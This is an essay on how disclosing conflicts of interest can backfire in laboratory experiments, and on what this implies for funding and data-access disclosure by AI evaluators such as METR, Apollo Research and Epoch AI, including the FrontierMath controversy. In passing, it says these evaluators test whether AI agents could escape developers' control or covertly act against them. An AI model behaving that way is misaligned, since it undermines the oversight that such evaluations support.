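# How Disclosing Conflicts of Interest Can Backfire, and What This Means for AI Funding Disclosure

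## The coin-jar and house-price experiments

A person has a conflict of interest when a personal interest gives them a reason to act against their professional duty. A doctor may prescribe a drug whose maker funds her research, or an auditor may sell consulting services to the company whose books he checks. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict to the people who rely on the advice. They can then discount the advice, which means moving their own judgment away from it because its source may be biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore of Carnegie Mellon University tested this remedy in the laboratory and found that it backfired. Advisors gave more biased advice when the people they advised knew about the conflict than when it stayed hidden, and those people did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra bias.

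Disclosing who paid for an AI evaluation, research paper or policy report is the same remedy. None of the experiments below involved AI, so applying them to AI work is inference. But if the result carries over, a funding statement could leave readers worse off than no statement.

Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest either includes disclosure or consists of nothing else, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011). Most medical journals ask their authors for disclosure, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, devotes a section to it. Disclosure is appealing partly because it costs little and needs little regulation, as Loewenstein, Sah and Cain told physicians in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2012).

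### What disclosure has to achieve

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which has the same title as the 2005 article, gives the fullest account of the experiments. It sets three conditions for disclosure to work. First, recipients must be able to estimate whether, and how much, the conflict has influenced the advisor. Second, they must be able to correct for that influence. Third, the disclosure must not cause harm of its own that recipients leave uncorrected. The experiments were unusual in addressing the third condition, since people who defend disclosure mostly consider the first two.

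Economic theory gave some reason for optimism. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender advising a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's. The receiver knows the sender's incentives and takes them into account when interpreting every message. Precise messages then lose their value, because the sender would skew them and the receiver would correct for the skew. The sender can still convey rough information by dividing the range of possible values into bands and revealing only which band contains the true value.

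For example, suppose a jar holds between $10 and $30, with every value equally likely. The advisor wants the recipient's estimate to be $2 above the truth and dislikes misses in either direction equally. The most this advisor can credibly report is whether the jar holds more or less than $16. A recipient who hears "below $16" guesses the midpoint, $13, and one who hears "above $16" guesses $23. If the jar holds exactly $16, the advisor wants a guess of $18, which is $5 from either one, so the advisor has no reason to lie when the amount is above or below $16. An advisor who wants the estimate to be only $1 too high can credibly report which of three ranges the amount falls in. One who wants it to be $5 or more too high can't credibly report anything, so the recipient guesses $20.

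In the model, a known conflict leaves the recipient with less detail but never causes systematic error. Cain points out that the model omits recipients who don't know the advisor's incentives. Disclosure makes those incentives common knowledge, so the 1982 analysis can't explain the effects of that change. The model also assumes purely selfish advisors, who have no professional conscience for disclosure to relax.

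### The coin jars

The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, who came in groups of six to ten. The experimenters randomly assigned each one to be an advisor or a recipient (called an "estimator" in the article) and kept the roles fixed for six rounds, each with a different jar of coins. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16.

In each round, the advisors examined a jar up close, knowing that the coins in it were worth between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value on a report form. An experimenter shuffled the forms and handed one to each recipient, so recipients didn't know whose advice they had. The recipients knew that the advisors had some information about the range, but did not know the range themselves. They saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, as the experimenter carried it across the room, and then wrote down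 their own estimates.

Recipients always earned money for accuracy. They received $5.00 for an estimate within 50 cents of the truth, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Aligned advisors earned on the same schedule as their recipients, who read this in a note on the form. Conflicted advisors earned more the further the recipient overestimated, from $1.00 for an overestimate of 50 cents to a dollar, up to $5.50 for anything more than $5 too high. The form had no note about pay for one group of conflicted advisors, while for the other it included a line directly under the suggested value stating that the advisor's pay depended on how high the recipient's estimate was.

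Cain describes that line as bold, underlined, 14-point type. Loewenstein and colleagues later called the coin-jar disclosures handwritten, apparently confusing them with those in the house-price study. The jar values and the wording of the note in the dissertation match the long extracts from the 2005 article quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*.

After filling in each form, advisors also wrote down what they really thought the jar was worth, and earned up to $2.00 for getting it right. Subtracting this private estimate from the advice gives a direct measure of exaggeration.

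| Coin-jar experiment (true mean value $18.16) | Aligned advisors | Conflicted, undisclosed | Conflicted, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Recipients' mean estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Recipients' mean absolute error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Recipients' pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

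Conflicted advisors inflated their advice, and disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, raising the advice by $4.00. Recipients reacted to the warning, and the average gap between the advice and their own estimate widened by about $2.50, from $5.17 to $7.64. That left roughly $1.50 of the extra inflation uncorrected, and the mean estimate rose by $1.33. (The $1.50 and $1.33 differ because the gap is an average of absolute differences.) Cain and colleagues attributed the advisors' behaviour to strategic exaggeration, in which they inflated their advice to offset the discounting they expected, and to moral licensing, in which they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

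The effect on advisors is statistically significant (p < .05) on all three of Cain's measures of exaggeration, after the removal of two absurd suggestions, $0.01 and $4,000, from a single advisor. This means that if disclosure did nothing, differences this large would occur less than one time in twenty. The evidence for an effect on earnings is weaker. With disclosure, recipients earned 34 cents less per round (p = .052) and advisors 36 cents more (p = .07), so both differences narrowly miss significance. The rise in the mean estimate (p = .19) and the increase in discounting (p = .11) are further from significance.

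Another problem is that people underestimate the value of jars of coins. The aligned advisors, who had every reason to be accurate, privately valued the average jar at $15.62, and the $27.06 jar at only $18.39. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later coin-jar experiment by Deck and Tracy, found the same bias in 24 people who guessed without advising anyone. Their mean guess was $14.61 against a true mean of $17.78, and the median guess was too low for 27 of 30 jars. Inflated advice in the 2005 experiment therefore often moved recipients' estimates closer to the true value. Recipients whose advisors had a hidden conflict made slightly smaller errors than recipients with aligned advisors. Under disclosure, the mean estimate came within two cents of the true mean, which complicates the 2005 paper's argument that disclosure does harm.

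Disclosure made individual estimates less accurate, raising the average error from $5.14 to $6.69 (p < .01), since estimates that are right on average can still be far off individually. Presumably some recipients discounted the advice heavily while others mostly accepted it, though the increase in spread was not significant. Cain also rescored the experiment as if each jar's value were what the aligned advisors privately believed it to be. On that scoring, disclosure cut recipients' pay from $1.89 to $1.42, and the difference becomes significant. This correction is reasonable, but it replaces the jars' real values with hypothetical ones, and using a better task was a more convincing fix.

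### House prices

The house-price experiment used a better task than the coin jar. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the study, and Cain's dissertation gives the figures. There were 261 participants, and the recipients estimated the sale prices of four houses near the campus in Pittsburgh. The true prices ranged from $175,000 to $200,384.

Recipients had unlimited time with an information packet that contained a photograph, a map and details such as floor area, number of rooms and year of construction. Advisors had the same packet plus the house's tax-assessed value and the sale prices of comparable houses nearby. Each recipient kept the same advisor for all four rounds, so an advisor who gave bad advice could in principle lose the recipient's trust. Advisors who disclosed had to copy out by hand a sentence about how they were paid, which made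 the disclosure harder to overlook. The researchers also added a group of aligned advisors who made no disclosure, to check whether a note about pay had an effect by itself, and they detected none.

The pay schedules resembled the earlier ones. Recipients earned $5.00 for an estimate within $2,500 of the sale price and nothing if they were more than $25,000 off. Conflicted advisors earned the maximum of $5.50 when the recipient's estimate was at least $50,000 too high.

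Advisors in all four groups had similar private estimates of the houses' values, with group averages between $200,500 and $204,000. Aligned advisors gave their recipients figures that were, on average, within $4,000 of their private estimates. Conflicted advisors gave figures that averaged $31,351 above their private estimates when the conflict was hidden and $51,562 above when they disclosed it (p < .05).

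Recipients did better than they had with the coins. They discounted the advice by $25,609 on average after a disclosure, significantly more than the $11,216 without one. Discounting also moved their estimates in the right direction, because people tended to overvalue these houses. Even recipients with aligned advisors guessed about $12,000 to $13,000 too high. But disclosure raised the advice by about $19,300 and the discounting by only about $14,400. With disclosure, recipients' pay fell by more than a third, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house (p < .05), while recipients with aligned advisors earned $1.86.

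The house-price experiment answers the most serious objections to the coin-jar experiment. The underestimation is gone, and the loss in pay is significant without any rescoring. However, the rise in the mean estimate with disclosure, from $221,209 to $229,605, is again not significant (p = .23), and neither is the increase in spread. The loss in pay comes from the two together, and its size must depend partly on the payment schedule, which gives nothing for a miss of more than $25,000. There is also no good evidence that the house-price advisors profited from disclosure. They earned $2.98 with it and $2.67 without it (p = .33). Yet Loewenstein and colleagues wrote in 2012, without qualification, that advisors made more money in both studies.

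Experience did not visibly help anyone resist the bias, which persisted in both experiments even after the researchers began announcing true values in the later rounds. With the coins, recipients earned $1.64 a round before this feedback and $1.35 once they had it, a difference that could easily be chance. Cain concedes that a handful of rounds gives people little chance to learn, but most people buy only a few houses in a lifetime and never find out what the ones they passed over sold for.

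Sunita Sah, who had worked with Cain and Loewenstein on the later overviews, repeated the main house-price study in 2019 with slight changes on the recipients' side. Advisors again gave more biased advice when they disclosed. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure raised recipients' estimates, made them less accurate or made recipients discount the advice more. But when the new data were pooled with the original, recipients did earn less under disclosure. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for the 2011 article *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, lists Sah's attempt as a success, which is fair for the advisor results but a bit generous for the recipient results. Three experiments now support the claim that disclosure can make advisors exaggerate, while the evidence that it leaves recipients poorer consists of smaller, noisier differences in the same direction.

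The original team wrote in 2005, "We do not believe that this is a general result." Cain expects disclosure to help repeat players such as institutional investors, who may have learned how much to discount conflicted advice. According to *A study of house prices* (2010), a University of Chicago press release, the authors still considered transparency desirable when the house-price article came out, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict and recipients can understand what they read.

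### Why recipients discount too little

Recipients knew they should distrust conflicted advice, and to some extent they did. But the right amount of distrust is hard to work out, because a recipient would need to know how tempting the advisor found the money and how much the advisor cared about being honest. People also tend to think of bias as deliberate corruption, whereas Cain cites research suggesting that much of it is unconscious. In the coin-jar experiment, conflicted advisors privately valued the jars at about a dollar more than aligned advisors did. This might hint that they had partly persuaded themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant.

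Anchoring makes things worse. When people have a number in mind, it pulls their judgment towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. In a demonstration that Cain borrows from Russo and Shoemaker, people add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treat the sum as a year, and say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then guess the actual year, which was 451. People whose phone numbers end in higher digits tend to guess later years.

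An anchor can influence people even when its source has an obvious interest in the outcome. In a study by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, a plaintiff asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million respectively, even though the judge said the attorneys' recommendations were not evidence. Expertise doesn't offer much protection either. In a task very similar to the house-price one, Northcraft and Neale changed a property's listing price and found that professional estate agents' appraisals moved with it.

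Cain and Moore tested whether warning people about an anchor reduces its influence. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and offered prizes of $100 to encourage accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population question, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million, and the correct answer was 281 million. Before answering, the students also read one of four warnings about the source of the suggestions. The warnings described the source as someone trying to make them answer too high, someone trying to make them answer too low, a random process, or, in the style of corporate boilerplate, someone who "may have been trying" to push them one way or another.

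The suggested answers strongly influenced students' answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. Students who knew that somebody wanted them to answer too high followed a high suggestion about as readily as students who believed that the number was random. The test was small, with about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and warning if the groups were equal, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. It also had no advisor with money at stake, and it does not prove that anchoring caused the weak discounting in the two main experiments. Still, it makes it doubtful that a blunter warning would have been enough. Recipients in the 2011 article discounted biased advice better when they also saw unbiased advice, which gave them a second number to compare it with.

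## When disclosure makes advisors more biased, and when less

The original team gave two explanations for the extra exaggeration. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors exaggerate more to offset the discounting they expect from recipients. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) compares this to yelling louder at people who have covered their ears. The second is moral licensing, in which advisors feel less guilty about exaggerating once the recipient has been warned. Both can happen at once. If an advisor thinks recipients will ignore the disclosure, he has no strategic reason to change his advice, but he may still exaggerate more because of moral licensing.

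Loewenstein and colleagues admit that strategic exaggeration is puzzling. If advisors care only about money, and more bias brings more money, they should exaggerate as much as possible even when the conflict is hidden, so disclosure couldn't make them exaggerate more. Something must therefore restrain them. It could be conscience, which licensing would weaken, or the pay scheme. Coin-jar advisors gained nothing from estimates much more than $5 too high, so an advisor who expected recipients to believe him completely had no reason to add more than that, while one who expected them to discount his advice did. But advisors with a hidden conflict added only $3.32 on average, so conscience, or the fear of looking ridiculous, was probably restraining some of them too.

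Two further studies in the 2011 house-price article examined the mechanisms separately. In the first, many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected a forewarned recipient to dismiss advice that was too obviously inflated. Advisors' expectations about how recipients will react can therefore make advice more or less biased. In the second, participants judged how unethical it was to deliberately give advice outside the range that contained the true number of jelly beans in a jar. They judged this less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing. It suggests that people think a warning excuses some deception, but a study of judgments can't show that this belief changes what advisors do.

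### How well moral licensing holds up

The term comes from a larger literature on good deeds followed by bad ones. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. The idea is that the first choice made them feel they had already acted morally, so they felt freer to favor a white applicant in the second.

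Attempts to repeat such findings have mostly failed. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) reran a random sample of licensing studies online with 2.5 times as many participants. Don Moore, who also worked on the coin-jar experiment, was on the team. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings, but it appeared in only 8% of the 25 replicated ones (two findings, one of them only marginally significant). In 20%, the effect was the opposite, with good deeds leading to better behaviour afterwards, and 72% showed no effect.

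Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* that online replications fail because nobody is watching the participants. They combined 115 experiments covering 21,770 participants and measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. After they adjusted for publication bias (the tendency of positive results to get published), g was 0.51 when other people observed the participants and −0.01 when they did not. If behaviour follows a bell curve, 0.51 means the average person in the licensed group behaved worse than about 70% of the control group. However, the 0.51 estimate is based on 11 effect sizes from 546 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79.

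It is hard to say which of these groups the advisors in the coin-jar experiment resemble, because they were anonymous to recipients but knew that someone would read their advice.

A bigger difficulty is that disclosure isn't much of a good deed, especially when the experimenter requires it. The advisor's excuse would instead be that the recipient had fair warning. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, liken this to poker, where bluffing is acceptable because everybody knows the rules. That excuse could work even if moral credit doesn't exist, so neither the failed replications nor Rotella and colleagues' positive result is more than weak evidence about it. The jelly-bean study is still the best direct support for licensing by disclosure. The extra exaggeration in the main experiments is consistent with either moral credit or the fair-warning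 excuse.

### Advisors who can refuse the conflict

In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, advisors could not refuse their conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments that tested what happens when advisors can.

The first experiment gave advisors no choice, as a baseline. Each of 97 advisors saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled in. Recipients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number filled in to within 10. The advisor earned $5 if the recipient's estimate was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosure again increased the bias in advice, which averaged 91.5 dots above the truth with disclosure and 28.9 without it (p = .002). Recipients trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but on average they didn't discount it, and their estimates were 100 dots too high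 instead of 14 (p = .005). This is clearer evidence that disclosure misleads recipients than either of the original experiments, though the fall in recipients' pay, from $1.37 to $0.65, again narrowly missed significance (p = .08).

The second experiment let 101 new advisors choose between a conflicted deal, which paid $10 for an estimate at least 100 dots too high, and an honest one, which paid $5 if the recipient was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted deal, but only 33% did when they knew the recipient would learn of their choice. With disclosure, the average bias in advice fell from 62 dots to 8, and recipients' pay rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisors who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

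In the third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, 39% accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure and 16% did when disclosure was mandatory. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, with 23% accepting. Every advisor who had refused the conflict chose to say so. But the researchers told recipients whenever an advisor chose not to disclose, and in ordinary life people often don't notice when nothing is disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films released without screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't realise that a film without reviews is probably bad.

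Disclosure helped in these experiments by reducing the number of conflicted advisors, but it did not make the remaining ones more honest. In the third experiment, advisors who took the conflicted deal overstated the number of dots by 144 on average without disclosure and by 146 with mandatory disclosure. Based on a similar comparison in the second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein suggest that licensing may not affect people who chose their own conflict. That might be right, but people who accept a conflict they have to reveal probably differ from people who accept a secret one, and only 14 advisors in the third experiment accepted a conflict they had to reveal.

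Evidence from medicine is mixed. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, spending on marketing, including gifts to physicians, trended downward from 2007 to 2010. Sah and Loewenstein expect disclosure to deter large conflicts as well as small ones, because a paid holiday looks much worse than a free pen. But a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, which Deck and Tracy cite, found that in US states whose laws required public disclosure, payments fell for physicians who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more.

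### Punishment and reputation

Church and Kuang let recipients decline to bet and let some of them punish bad advice, neither of which was possible in the coin-jar experiment. They split 202 students evenly into advisors and recipients, and each pair met once. The advisor knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, which made 38 the honest guess. The recipient knew only that it was between 1 and 100 and could bet up to 100 points ($10) on predicting it to within 10. Advisors earned more the higher the prediction was, but only if the recipient bet something.

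When punishment was available, recipients decided in advance whether they would give up 10 points, if they lost, to have an advisor who gave bad advice fined 25 points. Advice counted as bad if it was more than 10 away from the true number, 32. The fine was about as much as an advisor could gain by raising the prediction from 38 to 100.

| Church and Kuang's four groups | Advisors' average distance from 38 | Recipients' average error | Recipients' average pay (points) |
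|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict, no punishment | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Hidden conflict, punishment possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosed conflict, no punishment | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosed conflict, punishment possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Advice was significantly less biased with both disclosure and the threat of punishment than in the other three groups combined (p = .04). The threat seems to have been enough, as only 15% of recipients in that group signed up to punish. But this test doesn't show how much punishment adds to disclosure. With about 25 advisors in each group and a wide spread of advice, the difference between 15 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

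Disclosure alone did not backfire in Church and Kuang's experiment. Advisors were less biased with it, though not significantly (p = .22). Church and Kuang think advisors wanted to look unbiased so that recipients would bet. Advisors had some reason to worry that recipients wouldn't, because when punishment was unavailable, 22% of recipients who knew about the conflict bet nothing, compared with none of those who didn't know.

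Cain and Banker describe experiments by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure also reduced bias. Advisors in these experiments could build reputations over repeated rounds of a guessing game, and recipients received feedback. Deck and Tracy also gave advisors reputations but got the opposite result. Their 36 advisors estimated the value of two jars of coins, A and B, for recipients who would receive the contents of whichever jar they picked. An advisor earned 75 cents for each recipient who selected him and another 50 cents if that recipient picked jar A. Recipients rated advisors from one to five stars, and having one star more than the rival raised an advisor's chance of selection by about 32 percentage points.

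When the conflict was hidden, advisors showed no bias towards jar A. They valued a jar 11 cents lower when it was jar A than when it was jar B, a difference that could easily be chance. When the conflict was disclosed, they valued a jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A. A simple test gives p = .01, but the p-value rises to .099 after accounting for each advisor's many estimates, so the result is suggestive at best. Recipients did not rate advisors significantly worse when the conflict was disclosed. They would have struggled to notice a 52-cent bias, because they learned the true value of the jar they picked but only a rough value, up to $2 off, for the other.

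### Professional norms

In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) argues that disclosure reminds advisors how people in their position are supposed to behave. When ordinary participants played financial advisors, a role in which they considered self-interest normal, disclosure tended to increase bias. When they played medical advisors, who are supposed to put patients first, it tended to reduce bias. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias in both fields. Sah also replicated the house-price result for advisors, so the disagreement is only about when disclosure backfires.

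### Cain and Banker's reply

Cain and Banker reply that disclosure looks good in these experiments because the experiments make lies unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt's advisors knew the true value to within a very narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. Feedback then exposed these lies, so recipients in the next round knew that the advisor making the disclosure had lied before. In Church and Kuang's experiment, dishonest advisors paid a fine whenever their recipient had requested one and lost money, even if the recipient couldn't tell that the advice was dishonest.

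Real advisors usually have plausible deniability, meaning they can pass off biased advice as honest judgment. Many may even believe their advice is honest. Cain and Banker point out that analysts who rated Enron a "strong buy" plausibly thought it was one, and that doctors with ties to opioid makers could reasonably think they were relieving pain. They think unintentional bias is a much more common problem than corruption, and that disclosure is poorly suited to addressing it.

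The reply is convincing about reputation and punishment. Church and Kuang had already conceded that penalties are less certain in the real world than in their experiment. Deck and Tracy's experiment, which came out a year after the reply, also supports it. Their advisors had reputations to protect but could always claim to have misjudged a jar, and disclosure made them more biased.

Cain and Banker's critique is less convincing about professional norms. They object that in some of Sah's experiments the medical advisors knew they were recommending the worse option, while the financial advisors had plausible deniability, so the norm may not explain the difference. But they acknowledge that when Sah removed deniability from both settings, disclosure still reduced lying under medical norms. They are right that this result reveals little about honest mistakes, but it is still evidence that norms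 affect deliberate deception.

The distinction between lying and unintentional bias also weakens the evidence for Cain and Banker's own side. Advisors in the coin-jar study recommended figures well above their own private estimates, so much of their exaggeration was deliberate. In the first dot experiment, advisors knew the exact answer, and disclosure tripled the bias. Disclosure can clearly backfire when advisors lie and recipients can't catch them. Its effect on bias that advisors are unaware of is largely untested, even though Cain and Banker consider such bias the main problem.

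They don't discuss Sah and Loewenstein's finding that disclosure leads advisors to refuse conflicts, and their argument doesn't undermine it, because refusing a conflict protects recipients even if they can't spot a lie. But the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. An advisor in the dot experiments could profit from the conflicted deal only if the recipient got the answer badly wrong. Someone who sincerely believes a consulting fee won't affect her judgment has less reason to turn it down.

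### Conditions that push the effect each way

Disclosure is more likely to increase bias when:

- advisors cannot avoid the conflict, which was true in all the experiments with the clearest backfire;
- recipients cannot tell biased advice from an honest mistake, even if they can rate their advisors;
- advisors see self-interest as normal in their role;
- advisors expect recipients to discount the advice without dismissing it.

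It is more likely to reduce bias when:

- advisors can refuse the conflict and know that recipients will learn of their choice, or will notice if they keep quiet about it (the best-supported condition, with two experiments behind it);
- someone can reliably identify bad advice and penalise it;
- the advisor's profession expects clients or patients to come first;
- recipients can walk away, although the evidence here is only that disclosure did not make things worse.

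## Funding and access disclosure by AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models and reports on their abilities or risks. Policymakers and customers rely on these reports because the evaluator has seen something they haven't, often an unreleased model. Recipients in the experiments relied on advisors for much the same reason.

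Evaluators may have to disclose many interests besides fees. Developers also give them grants, free computing and early access to models, write papers with them and hire their staff. An evaluator may hope for another contract, and its investors may own shares in the company it is testing. Some relationships are hard to classify. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to help assess OpenAI's training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work.

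An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on them for access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has little need for the companies' money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But only the developer can provide an unreleased model or records of how its staff use that model, and the developer can stop providing them.

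METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is unusually frank about how METR's dependence on good relationships with these companies affected its work. METR let any of them leave the exercise silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims could be ordinary editing, but letting companies leave silently is more worrying, because readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

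Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, partly because it can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. He also objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These criticisms concern what the standard permits and don't establish that any evaluator has softened a report.

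### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test, made up of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours or more to solve. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress, announced it in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them, but the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support.

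On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but did not disclose that OpenAI could see the problems and most of the solutions. This access became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised (Fortune, 2025).

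Besiroglu wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the funder or the funder's access to the data until around the o3 launch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* adds that the agreement never prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI had told some of them this, without naming the company, but many didn't know. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, so OpenAI controlled when the public learned about the funding. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement.

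Accounts of what OpenAI could see also changed. Besiroglu first said that OpenAI had not seen a holdout set, a group of problems kept back for independent testing. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development. He personally believed the o3 score was legitimate but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on the new problems. Epoch AI then clarified that it was finalising 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this arrangement would not test the model on problems OpenAI had never seen.

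Because the disclosure came late, mathematicians who would have refused to help OpenAI lost the chance to refuse, and readers could mistake o3's score for a result on problems that no developer had seen. Earlier disclosure would have prevented both harms, but only if it had covered OpenAI's access to the problems. Publishing the December acknowledgement earlier would have helped very little, because "support" could mean almost anything.

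Other issues would have remained even with full and prompt disclosure. OpenAI could still have run the benchmark on its unfinished models as often as it liked, which its competitors could not do. Its promise not to train on the benchmark's problems was verbal, and outsiders had no obvious way to check it. Epoch AI would still have had a reason to keep a large customer happy. OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems by the time of the clarification, and the two organisations were still working together in 2026.

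Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Its disclosures have since become much more specific. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest set, Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20 entirely. This partly meets Romer's objection.

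Reporting scores separately for the problems OpenAI has and those it lacks gives better evidence about the effect of OpenAI's access than any funding statement could. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the held-out ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, they should have scored higher on those problems. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro did score higher where OpenAI has the solutions (52%) than where it doesn't (42%), but a gap that size could easily be chance. The samples are small, and the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier.

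Funding disclosure also would not have addressed plain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These 147 problems made up 42% of the benchmark.

### What evaluators accept, refuse and publish

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests whether models might covertly act against their developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should charge a fair market price, as they would in a mature industry. Epoch AI combines grants with paid work, which it lists in *Funders*.

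| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes from developers | Free use of models, but no money | Market-rate fees | Fees and commissions, alongside grants and donations from others |
| What it refuses | Donations from employees of frontier AI companies | Fees that depend on the result; separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates | No general ban on industry money |
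| Other safeguards | Discloses remaining conflicts in its assessments | Excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation | Looks for full editorial independence; discloses sponsorship and data access |

Each policy leaves a possible source of bias. METR makes heavy use of free model access, and its rules on donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Apollo's fees don't depend on the result of an evaluation, but a customer who dislikes the result can hire another evaluator next time. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains when the industry does well, whichever company is paying for a project.

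The developer's power over publication may matter more than any of this, and it varies between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what was missing from one redacted evaluation, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning.

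The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the final text, though they could redact their own non-public information. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

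Mowshowitz quotes the more detailed terms that Apollo negotiated for a four-month project inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

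Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the clearest terms, in a note on its test of xAI's Grok 4 model. xAI paid for the test and provided computing credits. Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of how the model performs. Grok 4 scored 2%. Epoch AI could offer these terms partly because it was running a fixed test and didn't need xAI's secrets.

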